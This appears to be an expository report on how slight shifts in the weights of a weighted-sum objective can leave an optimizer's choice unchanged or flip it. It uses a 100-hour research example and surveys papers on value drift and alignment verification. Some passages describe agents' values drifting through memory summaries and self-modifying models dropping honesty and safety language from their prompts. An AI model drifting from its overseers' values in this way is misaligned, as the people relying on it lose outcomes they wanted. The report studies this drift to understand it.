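# How small shifts in value weights change what a strong optimizer does

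## Values, weights and the set of possible outcomes

An AI system that values more than one thing has to decide how much of one it will give up for another. The simplest mathematical model of such a system gives each value a numerical weight, and the system picks the outcome with the largest weighted total. This report is about what happens in that model when the weights change slightly but the values stay the same.

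Suppose a system has 100 hours of computer time for a research project and must divide them between two things it values: producing new results (value A) and checking those results for errors (value B). Its weights are 0.49 on A and 0.51 on B. Then the weights change to 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B. Is that a small change?

The change in the weights is numerically small, but nobody can tell from the weights alone how it affects the division of the 100 hours. That depends on what an hour of each activity yields, whether the yield falls with more hours, what else the system could do with its time, and how reliably it finds the best option. Under some assumptions the best division moves by a couple of hours, and under others it jumps from all checking to none.

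### The weighted sum and what it ranges over

A *value weight* is how much one unit of a value counts relative to one unit of another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it in nearly these words and follows the usual convention that the weights are positive and add up to 1. This convention doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the ratio of the weights. Doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, one unit of A (new results) is at first worth 0.96 units of B (checking), which is 0.49 divided by 0.51. After the shift it is worth 1.04 units, about 8 percent more.

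The weights set how much of one thing the system will give up to get more of another. The result also depends on which outcomes are possible, so a weight of 0.49 does not mean 49 hours. A weight also depends on the unit. If the system counted A in pairs, each unit of A would be twice as large, so A would need twice the weight relative to B to describe the same preferences.

The *weighted sum* multiplies the amount of each value by its weight and adds the results. Write w for the list of weights and z for the list of amounts achieved, and the weighted sum is w·z. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the same definition under the name "linear scalarization function", scalarization being the step that turns several numbers into one. Assume for now that an hour of either activity yields one unit of the matching value. If the system spends 60 hours on results and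 40 on checks, then z = (60, 40), and with the old weights

w·z = (0.49 × 60) + (0.51 × 40) = 49.8.

With the new weights the same 60 and 40 score 50.2. Nothing in the world is different, only the score.

The system chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. A simple policy is "Produce for 60 hours, then check for 40." Another is "Check each result as it comes in, and after any error recheck the last ten." Under the second policy, the division of hours depends on how many errors turn up. So a policy's z is the expected amount of each value, averaged over the ways things might go. Hayes and colleagues call it the policy's value vector.

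The *feasible set* contains every combination of values that the system could bring about. If the system has 100 hours and each hour produces one unit of either value, the set contains every pair of amounts that add up to 100 or less, which forms a triangle on a graph. It includes (60, 40) but not (60, 60), whatever the weights. It also includes (50, 40), but that pair leaves ten hours idle, which the system could use to increase either value without reducing the other. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the feasible combinations where the system cannot raise one value without lowering another. Here it is the slanted edge of the triangle, where the amounts add up to exactly 100. As long as both weights are positive, the highest score always lies on that edge.

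The edge is straight only because of the assumption about yields. If the first hours of checking catch the glaring errors and later hours find little, the edge bows outward, and it does so without any change in the weights. (Usage varies a little: Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, apply "feasible set" to the options themselves and keep "Pareto front" for the combinations of values that the best options produce.)

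Lu and colleagues also trained language models on mathematics problems, using a reward that was a weighted sum of accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each scored 0 or 1. One set of weights was 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and another was 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Under the first set, an answer that is correct and clear but long would score 0.75, and one that is short and clear but wrong would score 0.5. Under the second set, they would score 0.625 and 0.75, so the wrong answer would get the higher reward even though accuracy still counts for something.

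A finished language model has no such list of numbers to look up. Developers may write a constitution, a document that says how the model should trade off values such as helpfulness and honesty when they conflict, but the model's conduct can differ from the text. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for something closer to a weight in the activations, the internal signals that a network computes as it runs. They gave each value a loading on a shared set of activation patterns and read a conflict between two values from the difference of their loadings. For pairs of values whose labels they had not used, the readings averaged between 0.69 and 0.81 across five models, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along these directions in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved the trade-off the intended way for all eight pairs they evaluated.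 The models therefore seem to contain something like value weights, but the readings are far from exact, and it would be rash to assume that each value has a separate weight that can be adjusted on its own.

A weighted sum also cannot express every preference. If a laboratory insists on 20 hours of checking, however many results it gives up, no fixed weight can describe how it values checking below that level. Hayes and colleagues make the general point and add that fairness between several people may be hard or impossible to express in a single reward.

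### Changes that look like a reprioritization

A *reprioritization* changes the weights of a set of values without adding or removing any. Hayes and colleagues discuss a water reservoir whose operators care about electricity, irrigation and the risk of floods. If the authorities decide one year that floods matter more than they used to, the lake, the gates, the rainfall and the three aims all stay the same, but how much of one aim is worth giving up for another changes.

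From outside, a change in a value's weight can look the same as several other changes. Suppose the research system used to spend 50 of its 100 hours on checking and now spends 20. Its weight on checking may have fallen. But it may have lost the value altogether, and still check for 20 hours because bad results slow down its production of further results. It may also have gained a value, such as saving electricity, that leads it to check less because checking uses a lot of power. Or its values may be the same, but it has learned that its checking program misses most errors, so it now expects an hour of checking to catch fewer of them.

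*Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, draws the last of these distinctions, between derived and fundamental changes of preference. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will strongly prefer the left one after learning that it is the winner. This change is derived, because the person wanted a winning ticket all along. A change is fundamental when it alters a preference that doesn't depend on any other. A reprioritization, as this report uses the word, is fundamental in this sense. If the system only ever checked its results because it thought its users wanted checks, then checking was never one of its values, and learning more about its users can change its behaviour without changing any weight.

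Strohmaier and Messerli recount that the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, arguing in 1977 that even addiction and fashion fit a model in which tastes never change. On this account, people who gave up shoulder pads wanted social distinction before and after, and only the means of getting it had changed. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that many models fit the same behaviour, so the existence of such a model does not prove that it is the right one.

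*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that try to infer what people want and believe from what they do. By the survey's count, a complete record of behaviour in a problem with ten situations and two possible actions in each provides 10 numbers, but the rewards, beliefs and degree of patience behind it contain 211 unknowns. Many different sets of rewards therefore produce exactly the same behaviour.

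These explanations fit the same behaviour in one set of surroundings, but may not in another. Rawat and Rust note that two sets of rewards that agree perfectly in one environment can lead to different behaviour when actions have different consequences. They also report a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. The research system allows the same kind of test. If checking took almost no resources, a system that merely gave it less weight would check nearly everything, whereas one that no longer valued avoiding errors would check only as far as this sped up production. Supplying a checker that uses little power, or good evidence that the old program works after all, would distinguish the other two explanations as well. A log of hours spent is not enough to establish that a reprioritization took place.

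### How the weights of a deployed system might move

The most direct way to change a model's priorities is further training. Developers can change the value weights in the reward and continue training, and Lu and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the weights during the training run. There is some reason to think that training often adjusts the priorities among values a model already has. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares a base model, which has learned to predict text, with an instruction-tuned version from the same family, which was later trained to follow requests. The base model already shifted its priorities in a structured way under pressure. This fits the idea that instruction tuning calibrates an existing capacity, but a comparison within one family can't establish that it does.

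Deployed agents can learn through stored notes while the underlying model stays unchanged. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach: training is expensive, and it can damage abilities the model already has. Accumulated memory is then a second way for value weights to shift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a mild user preference can grow stronger each time the agent summarizes its notes, until the agent violates what the user wanted. In the 100-hour example, a note that the team would like results a little sooner might become, after several summaries, a note that speed comes first.

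Experiments show that memory can shift behaviour. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how agents chose settings for software tools when they had no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Biased memories pushed important settings toward worse values in every model tested, and neutral memories had a much smaller effect. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored personal details had medium to large effects on the reasoning that models wrote out for open-ended questions. Neither result shows that a value weight changed, because a false belief can also change behaviour. For example, an agent may give constant weight to its user's wishes but act differently because its notes misreport them.

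The remaining route is reflection, in which a system examines and revises its own aims. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* raises the possibility that an AI with good values could reason its way to simpler but worse ones, for instance by folding several specific prohibitions into a general rule against harm. That would replace values as well as reweight them. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, says that an AI which modifies itself for long enough will probably reach a state where its core preferences hardly change.

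Evidence from existing models is mixed and thinner than these forecasts. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, in 54 separate runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared repeatedly in the prompts of all six. But in 22 runs, the model at some point dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from its prompt. Words in a prompt are weak evidence about conduct, however. When Stroganov had a judge compare answers written before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, the judge could not reliably tell which answers were better for any of them.

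In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short value statements, some favouring bold changes and others caution. On a programming contest task, the bold agents scored well above the cautious ones. When the agents could rewrite their own statements, the spread in scores across all the groups shrank to about a third of its original size, as the bold agents did worse and the cautious ones did better. Most of the rewritten statements had become highly specific to the task, so it is hard to say how much the agents had changed their priorities and how much they were just recording what they had learned about the task.

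### Where the question comes from

Operations research, the study of how to plan things like production and transport, has long dealt with problems that have several objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls the weighted sum the most common way to combine them, citing work that goes back to 1968. Sensitivity to weights is a practical nuisance for the people who use this method. Hayes and colleagues describe a routine in which an engineer guesses at a set of rewards and penalties, runs the system, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They warn that outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power output.

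The same question comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The worry there is that a system that pursues slightly wrong values strongly enough will produce outcomes that are very bad by the original values. *Formalizing the fragility of values* endorses this worry, but also says that small changes usually have small effects and that working out how concerned to be is largely a job for mathematics.

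## Why a small shift usually changes nothing and sometimes changes everything

The effect of a small shift depends on where in the feasible set the best outcome lies. A *corner* is a feasible combination that is not a mixture of other feasible combinations. The triangle in the 100-hour example has corners at (100, 0), (0, 100) and (0, 0). The combination (60, 40) is not a corner, because it mixes 60 percent of (100, 0) with 40 percent of (0, 100). For any weights, some corner has the highest weighted sum or ties for it.

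To see why, suppose that a combination z is a mixture of two others, p and q, with a share t of p. Then

w·z = t(w·p) + (1 − t)(w·q).

The score of a mixture is a weighted average of the scores of its parts. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, (100, 0) scores 49 and (0, 100) scores 51, so (60, 40) scores 0.6 × 49 + 0.4 × 51 = 49.8. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so no mixture, whether of two combinations or more, can outscore all of its parts. If a feasible set is bounded and includes its own edge, every combination in it is either a corner or a mixture of corners, so none scores higher than the best corner.

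The set has to be bounded because otherwise the system could always get more of everything, and no outcome would be best. The set can have curved sides and dents. The proof also allows ties. If two corners share the top score, every mixture of them has that score too.

### Regions of weights

Suppose the feasible set has flat sides and a finite number of corners. A corner is best as long as its weighted sum is at least as high as that of every other corner. Each comparison is a linear condition on the weights, so the weights that meet all of them form a region with straight borders. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) derives such regions from a finite list of linear constraints, and *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) calls the division of the weights into these regions the weight set decomposition. The best corner stays the same while the weights remain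 inside a region. On a border two corners tie, and beyond it the other corner is best.

The 100-hour example has one border that matters, at equal weights. Suppose the research system can also check each result while the data are still in memory, which saves enough time to yield 70 units of results and 60 units of checks. If the weight on results is w and the weight on checks is 1 − w, this combined plan beats pure checking when 70w + 60(1 − w) is more than 100(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 0.364. It beats pure production when w is below about 0.667.

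The shift from 0.49 to 0.51 now changes nothing. The combined plan scores 64.9 before and 65.1 after, and neither of the other plans scores more than 51. But a shift from 0.66 to 0.67, which is half the size, changes which plan scores highest. At 0.66 the combined plan leads pure production by 66.6 to 66.0, and at 0.67 it trails by 66.7 to 67.0, so the system drops from 60 units of checking to none. The weights just before the shift produced a *near-tie*, in which two quite different options score almost equally.

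The region of weights that favours a corner is wide if the corner is sharp and narrow if it is blunt. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), a paper on automatic controllers, describes this region as the set of directions that point outward at the corner, and a sharp corner has more of them. The paper uses this to find the weights at which a weighted sum gives the same result as a strict order of priorities. Perini, Helfrich and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems*, note that an option with a small region may be a poor choice for someone unsure of the weights, since a slight change would favour another option.

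### How often a small shift matters

Optimal policies sit at corners, at least if ties are set aside, and a sharp corner holds the choice in place while the weights move inside its region. The corner result therefore does not imply that optimal policies flip, though people sometimes summarize it that way.

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) give a very simple case in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. An agent on a grid receives a reward of c times its horizontal position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 5 to 4, or from 0.2 to 0.1, does not change the best policy, but changing it from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the policy. They describe the general relationship between the reward and the best policy as piecewise continuous with sparse discontinuities, and say that they have not seen exceptions in practice. However, they made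 this remark in passing and did not set out to count the discontinuities.

With two values, few small shifts in weight can have large effects. As w rises from 0 to 1, the amount of A in the best outcome never falls. If w rises in fifty steps of 0.02, all the steps together can move A by no more than its full range, from its lowest amount to its highest. The average step therefore moves A by at most 2 percent of that range, and at most two steps can move it by half the range or more. This holds for every feasible set, whether its sides are flat or curved. The shape of the set only determines whether the movement is spread over many steps or concentrated in a few.

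This is reassuring only if the starting weights could be anywhere, and they may not be. An engineer who adjusts the weights until neither value dominates could end up right next to a border, because when a problem has only two good options, the behaviour looks undecided only there. An engineer who sets the weights without looking at the behaviour has no particular reason to end up near a border.

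### The best score moves smoothly even when the choice jumps

Berge's maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, applies when the score depends continuously on the option and the weights, and the options form a closed, bounded set that stays the same when the weights change. Under these conditions, the highest achievable score changes continuously with the weights, but the option that achieves it can change abruptly.

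The three plans show how both can be true. Each plan's score is a straight line when plotted against w, and the best score follows whichever line is on top. Where two lines cross, the top edge has a kink but no gap. At the border of w = 2/3, the combined plan and pure production both score 66.7, so the best score passes smoothly from one line to the other while the amount of checking falls from 60 to 0. A developer who tracked only the system's score would see nothing unusual at that moment. (How much the new choice loses by the old weights is the subject of the next section.)

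By Berge's theorem, as the weights approach a border, the best options can only approach options that are among the best at the border. A much worse option therefore cannot suddenly become the best one. The set of best options can, however, shrink abruptly. In the original 100-hour example, every full division of the hours ties at w = 0.50, and only one of them is still best at 0.51. Where the best option is unique, the choice changes continuously, and if the options are a finite list, a small enough shift does not change it at all.

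Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applied the theorem to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Xu proved that the long-run value of each action changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the reward, where γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which a reward is discounted for each step of delay. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action. Such ties may be common in language models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, derivations that reach the same answer earn the same reward whether they are short, long or made up, and a slight bonus for brevity or format can determine which kind the model learns to write.

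This result covers any change in the reward, and a reprioritization is only one kind. If two answers contain the same amount of every value, they tie at all weights, so no shift of weights will separate them. A reprioritization can break a tie only between answers that differ in the values they provide, such as when one is more accurate and the other is clearer.

### Why this also applies to sequences of decisions

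The system in these examples picks a finished outcome, but most AI systems make many decisions in a row, and early decisions affect which later ones come up. The corner result about outcomes carries over to these systems if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. This description is the policy's *occupancy measure*. With ten situations and two actions in each, it is a list of 20 shares that add up to 1.

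Only some lists of shares are possible. No share can be negative, and the system can be in a situation only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Suppose a check is the only way to reach the situation "error found", and one check in ten finds an error. Over a long run, the system is in that situation a tenth as often as it runs a check. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, write such conditions as linear equations, one for each situation, in a version where later steps count for less. The lists that satisfy linear equations and have no negative shares always form a set with flat sides.

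A policy's average reward is linear in the same description, because it is the sum of each action's share in each situation multiplied by the reward for taking it there. A weighted sum of several such rewards is also linear. Choosing a policy therefore again means choosing the point in a flat-sided set with the highest weighted sum, and the proof about corners applies without change.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners here are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 of them. All other policies choose at random in some situations and correspond to mixtures of deterministic ones. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the achievable amounts of each value also form a flat-sided set, and that every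 optimal policy for a single reward is a mixture of optimal deterministic policies.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that neighbouring corners belong to deterministic policies that differ in only one situation. Unless several ties coincide, crossing a border therefore changes the system's action in a single situation. The effect may be tiny if that situation is rare or the choice there matters little. It may also be very large, for example if the situation is the start of the project and the choice is whether to build a checking program.

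### The 100 hours under three kinds of returns

Whether a choice changes gradually or abruptly depends on the shape of the frontier, as the 100-hour example shows. Let x be the share of time spent on results (A), so 1 − x is the share spent on checks (B), and let w again be the weight on A.

With constant returns, A = x and B = 1 − x. The weighted sum is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

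This is a straight line in x with slope 2w − 1. At w = 0.49 the slope is −0.02, so every hour moved from checking to results lowers the score slightly, and the best choice is x = 0. At w = 0.51 the slope is +0.02 and the best choice is x = 1. The system goes from all checking to none because the same slight preference applies to each of the 100 hours.

Next, suppose that each further hour on an activity yields less than the one before. Take A = √x and B = √(1 − x). The system should now move time toward A until the next moment spent there adds as much to the score as a moment spent on B:

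w / (2√x) = (1 − w) / (2√(1 − x)).

Solving for x gives

x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

The share of time spent on results is 0.50 at w = 0.50 and 0.52 at w = 0.51. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the time planned for results from 48 hours to 52. The first hours on either activity are so productive that the system never drops one entirely while its weight is above zero.

With increasing returns, each further hour adds more than the last, perhaps because the system gets better with practice. Suppose it spends a share x of its time on results and the rest on checks, producing A = x² and B = (1 − x)², with weights w and 1 − w. An even split yields 0.25 of each, so it scores 0.25 at any weights. Spending everything on results scores w, and spending everything on checks scores 1 − w, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. As x increases, the weighted sum falls and then rises, so the best choice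 is always all results or all checks. It switches from checks to results when w passes 0.50.

The table adds two cases between constant returns and square roots, in which the yield is x raised to the power 0.99 or 0.9.

| Returns | Hours on A at w = 0.49 | At w = 0.50 | At w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing (squares) | 0 | 0 or 100 | 100 |
| Constant | 0 | any number | 100 |
| Barely diminishing (power 0.99) | 1.8 | 50 | 98.2 |
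| Slightly diminishing (power 0.9) | 40.1 | 50 | 59.9 |
| Diminishing (square roots) | 48.0 | 50 | 52.0 |

In the last three rows the choice changes continuously, but in one of them a shift of 0.02 still moves 96 of the 100 hours. Continuity alone therefore doesn't guarantee small effects. In the last row, quickly diminishing returns prevent large effects.

These rows also show another problem with the slogan about corners. With square roots, the frontier is a quarter circle. No point on a circle is a mixture of other points in the disc, so every point on this frontier is a corner. The best outcome is always at a corner, but it never flips because there is always another corner right beside it.

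Jiang and colleagues study traversal speed, the distance that the best outcome travels along a curved frontier per unit of weight. On the quarter circle, the speed is 2 at equal weights and falls to 1 at either end. On a flat-sided frontier, it is zero inside a region and has no finite value at a border. Jiang and colleagues show that equally spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced outcomes, and they offer a method for choosing weights that evens out the spacing. They also prove that the speed stays between two fixed positive limits under conditions that include a strong form of diminishing returns and constraints that do not switch on or off along the way, so the proof does not cover cases with a true flip. Their main example is reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The penalty bends the frontier's flat sides into a curve.

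### Frontiers that curve inward

With increasing returns, the frontier has a dent toward the origin. All combinations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, and the best feasible combination is where that line last touches the feasible set as it moves outward. The line last touches the set at the high points on either side of the dent, never at the bottom. Changing the weights tilts the line, and at some angle the best point jumps from one side of the dent to the other. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the classic source for this geometrical argument. Das and Dennis call it well known that a weighted sum gives points from every part of the frontier only if the curve is convex, which here means that it has no dents.

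Outcomes in a dent also lie on the Pareto frontier, so they are not bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to find a short path while staying clear of obstacles. A route between the obstacles would be a reasonable compromise, but it lies in a dent, so a planner that uses a weighted sum will never return it. In one problem with three objectives and 69 outcomes on the frontier, Perini and colleagues found that no choice of weights led to 49 of the outcomes.

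Dents also occur in engineering. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) studied the automatic design of structures, where lightness competes with stiffness or strength. They found frontiers made of pieces from several families of designs, with dents and sometimes gaps where one family gave way to another. Earlier work had often reported smooth frontiers without dents. A small change of weights at a dent or gap can replace one kind of structure with a quite different one.

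A system that may choose at random can partly fill a dent. With increasing returns, tossing a coin between 100 hours of results and 100 hours of checks yields 0.5 of each on average, twice what an even split of the time yields. This is why the set of average outcomes in the earlier discussion of policies has no dents. But the coin toss only replaces the dent with a flat stretch. Every mixture ties at equal weights, and one of the two extremes is best at any other weights, so a small shift past equal weights still flips the choice from one extreme to the other. On any single occasion, the laboratory also still gets either unchecked results or no results.

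### Objectives that avoid the jump, and what they cost

In the 100-hour example, the designers could avoid flips by replacing the weighted sum with any of several other rules for combining the values, though each has a drawback.

For each value, the weighted maximum, or Chebyshev, rule multiplies the shortfall from the most the system could achieve by the value's weight. It then chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With constant returns, the shortfall is 1 − x for results and x for checks. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, w(1 − x) = (1 − w)x, which gives x = w. Shifting w from 0.49 to 0.51 then moves the plan from 49 hours to 51. With increasing returns, the same shift moves it from about 48.5 hours to 51.5, through the dent that the weighted sum jumps over.

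For that last result, the system accepts about a quarter of the maximum it could achieve for each value, whereas the weighted sum would have delivered all of one. Whether this is a sensible compromise or a waste of 100 hours depends on how much the laboratory needs both. The rule also takes more computation. Kalavadia and colleagues note that when the options are routes through a network, the best route by a weighted sum is quick to find, but the weighted maximum makes the problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their search method usually finds good routes, 10 to 100 times faster than earlier planners for this rule, but doesn't guarantee that they are the best. Using the weighted sum as a shortcut is also risky. They prove that its route, judged by the weighted maximum, can be worse than the best one by a factor as large as the number of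 objectives.

Jumps still occur under the weighted maximum when the options are a finite list. In the problem with 69 outcomes, it made all 69 reachable, but Perini and colleagues still found a map of regions separated by borders. The jumps can be shorter, because an outcome that the weighted sum skips may now lie between two that used to be neighbours. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a smoothed version of the rule to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, on city-planning problems whose frontiers have dents and breaks.

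The system could also multiply the values, maximizing A raised to the power w times B raised to the power 1 − w. In the 100-hour example this gives x = w under all three kinds of returns, so the shift again moves two hours. Because the product is zero if either value is zero, the system will never abandon a value completely. The designers may want that, but it also means the system will give up almost any amount of results to avoid having no checks at all. The rule requires a meaningful zero point for each value and does not work with negative amounts. If the options are few and far apart, a small shift in weight can still switch the system to a very different option, just as it can when the values are added.

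The designers can also replace a weight with a fixed minimum, such as at least 49 units of checking, and let the system produce as many results as it can within that limit. With constant returns, raising the minimum from 49 to 51 moves exactly two hours to checking. De Weer and colleagues compare this method with the weighted sum and note that a suitable limit can select any point on the frontier, including those in dents. They add that the method gives no answer if the limit is impossible to meet, and that some limits are too loose to have any effect. A minimum of 49 also rules out trade-offs that would reduce checking below 49 units, and it gives no credit for further checks above 49, even if they take almost no time.

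A small change in the minimum can also have a large effect. Suppose the research system must commit to one of its three plans, and the laboratory requires at least 60 units of checking. The combined plan qualifies and yields 70 units of results. If the laboratory raises the minimum to 61, only pure checking qualifies, and the results fall from 70 units to zero.

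## What a flip costs, and by whose standard

Under constant returns, raising the weight on results from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the research system from all checking to none, yet the system loses little by its original weights. If the full 100 hours yield one unit of either value, all checking scores 0.51 by those weights and all results scores 0.49. The *loss by the old weights* is how much worse the new choice is than the old one, scored with the weights from before the shift. Here it is 0.02 out of 0.51, or about 4 percent.

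### A small shift can flip only a near-tie

The loss is small here for a general reason. Let w be the old weights and d the change in them, so that the new weights are w + d. Let z be the best outcome under the old weights and z' the best under the new ones. Because z' is best under the new weights, it scores at least as high as z by them:

(w + d)·z' ≥ (w + d)·z.

Rearranging gives

w·z − w·z' ≤ d·(z' − z).

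The left side is the loss from switching plans, measured by the old weights. The right side is the change in each value's weight times the change in its amount, summed over all the values. In the example, the weight on results rises by 0.02 and the amount rises by 1, while the weight on checks falls by 0.02 and the amount falls by 1, so the bound is 0.04. The actual loss is half of that, 0.02. The other 0.02 is what the system would lose, measured by its new weights, if it kept the old plan. These two losses always add up to the right side, d·(z' − z).

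The proof holds for a feasible set of any shape. It also shows that a shift can move the system from z to z' only if their scores under the old weights were within d·(z' − z) of each other, so a small shift can flip only a near-tie. If the system had started with a weight of 0.1 on results, checking would have led by 0.8, and closing that gap would have required raising the weight by 0.4. A system therefore has little to lose, by its current weights, from a small shift, which matters for whether it has a motive to protect those weights.

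The bound grows with the distance between the two outcomes. A system with a million hours would lose 10,000 times as many units in the same flip, although the loss would still be 4 percent.

Similar results appear in research on planning with uncertain prices, where a planner maximizes a weighted sum whose weights come from a forecast. The loss from acting on a wrong forecast is called regret. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) bounds the average regret in terms of the forecast error and the greatest distance between any two feasible plans. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) uses a "distance to degeneracy", the distance from a set of weights to the nearest tie. If this distance is larger than the largest possible error, the decision cannot change and the regret is zero. *Low-Rank Denoising for Predict-then-Optimize*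 (2026) shows that when the error is random, the chance of any regret falls exponentially with the square of the margin.

### When the loss shrinks faster than the shift

On a smoothly curved frontier, halving the shift also roughly halves the distance the outcome moves, so d·(z' − z) falls to about a quarter. The loss is then proportional to the square of the shift (second order).

The loss can be small, as in the square-root case. Raising the weight on results from 0.50 to 0.51 moves two hours from checking to results, which lowers the score under the old weights from 0.70711 to 0.70697, or about 0.02 percent. Raising the weight to 0.52 instead moves four hours and lowers the score by about 0.08 percent.

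The loss is so small because, at the best split, moving a moment from checking to results gains as much as it loses, so moving the first few hours loses almost nothing. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) goes too far as a general rule when it describes maxima of this kind as "inevitably quite flat". With constant returns and a weight of 0.1 on results, the best plan is all checking, and moving even the first hour to results loses eight ninths of that hour's value.

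Even a smooth frontier may be flat only over a very short range. When returns barely diminish (the power 0.99), the shift from 0.49 to 0.51 moves 96 hours and causes a 3.8 percent loss, nearly as much as the true flip. The loss follows the square of the shift only for shifts of up to a few thousandths.

On a flat-sided frontier, the loss is also second-order, but only when averaged over many starting weights, not for any single flip. Suppose the weight on results is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 1, and then rises by 0.02. The system flips only if the weight started between 0.48 and 0.50, which has a 2 percent chance. The average loss from a flip is 0.02, so the average loss over all starting weights is 0.0004. If the weight rises by 0.01 instead, both the chance of a flip and the average loss from one halve, so the average over all starting weights falls to 0.0001.

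*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves this for flat-sided sets in any number of dimensions and gives an exact formula. Each border's contribution depends on how likely the weights are to lie there, how far apart the two outcomes are, and how directly the error points across the border. The authors tested the result on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube by perturbing randomly drawn weights. They measured exponents between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the 2 expected if the loss follows the square of the error.

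The theorem assumes the weights are spread smoothly and do not bunch up at a border, so it may not hold for weights an engineer has tuned until neither value dominates.

### The same flip by other people's weights

So far we have judged outcomes only by the system's own weights. Suppose the people in the laboratory care much more about errors than the system does, and would weight results at 0.1 and checks at 0.9. While the system's weight on results is 0.49, it spends all 100 hours on checking, as the people would choose. By their weights, this scores 0.9, the highest score possible.

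Then the system's weight rises to 0.51 and it stops checking. The system has lost 0.02 out of 0.51 by its old weights. The people now get 0.1, so they have lost 0.8 out of 0.9, or 89 percent.

The bound does not protect the people, because it compares the system's new weights with its old ones. If we replace the old weights with the people's, the difference on each value is 0.41 and the bound is 0.82, which allows nearly everything to be lost. Of that 0.41, 0.39 existed before the shift, but with only these options, the system's old weights still favoured the option the people preferred, by a narrow margin.

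With square-root returns, the people would have had a warning, because at a weight of 0.49 the system already spends 48 hours on results when they would want about one. The shift lowers their score only slightly, from 79 percent of the best possible to 77 percent. That loss is about 2.5 percent of their best score, while the system loses 0.08 percent by its old weights. For small shifts, the system's loss grows with the square of the shift, but the people's loss grows in proportion to it, because the system starts near its own best allocation and far from theirs.

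*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines alignment by the people's standard, calling a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward. By this definition, the system is exactly aligned when its weight on results is 0.49. The paper also describes the set of weights for which every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the human. With constant returns, this set includes every weight on results below 0.50. It excludes 0.50 itself, where all divisions of the hours tie for the system and most of them are bad for the people. A system at 0.49 passes the test just as one at 0.10 does, so a pass alone does not show how close the weights are to the border.

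Someone who could read the weights would see the difference at once, but someone who saw only the behaviour would need to change the situation to find it. If each hour of production yielded twice as much, for example, the people would still prefer checking, by 0.9 to 0.2, but the system would switch to results, by 0.98 to 0.51. Brown and colleagues prove that, in principle, a tester needs only two specially built environments to verify alignment across all environments with the same situations and human reward. The tester must be able to see the robot's whole policy in both, and the robot must act optimally on some reward.

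Practical tests are less certain. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues built tests from answers about which of two drives was better. The best tests were always right when a program with a known reward gave the answers. In a small pilot with people's answers, the test was right 72 percent of the time.

### Three measures of how much the values changed

Whether the system still has the same values after a shift depends on what we measure. We could measure how far the weights moved, how much the behaviour changed, or how much worse the new behaviour scores under the old weights.

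The three-plan example shows how these measures differ. When the combined plan (70 units of results and 60 of checks) is available, raising the weight on results from 0.49 to 0.51 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 switches the optimizer to pure production.

| Measure | From 0.49 to 0.51 | From 0.66 to 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
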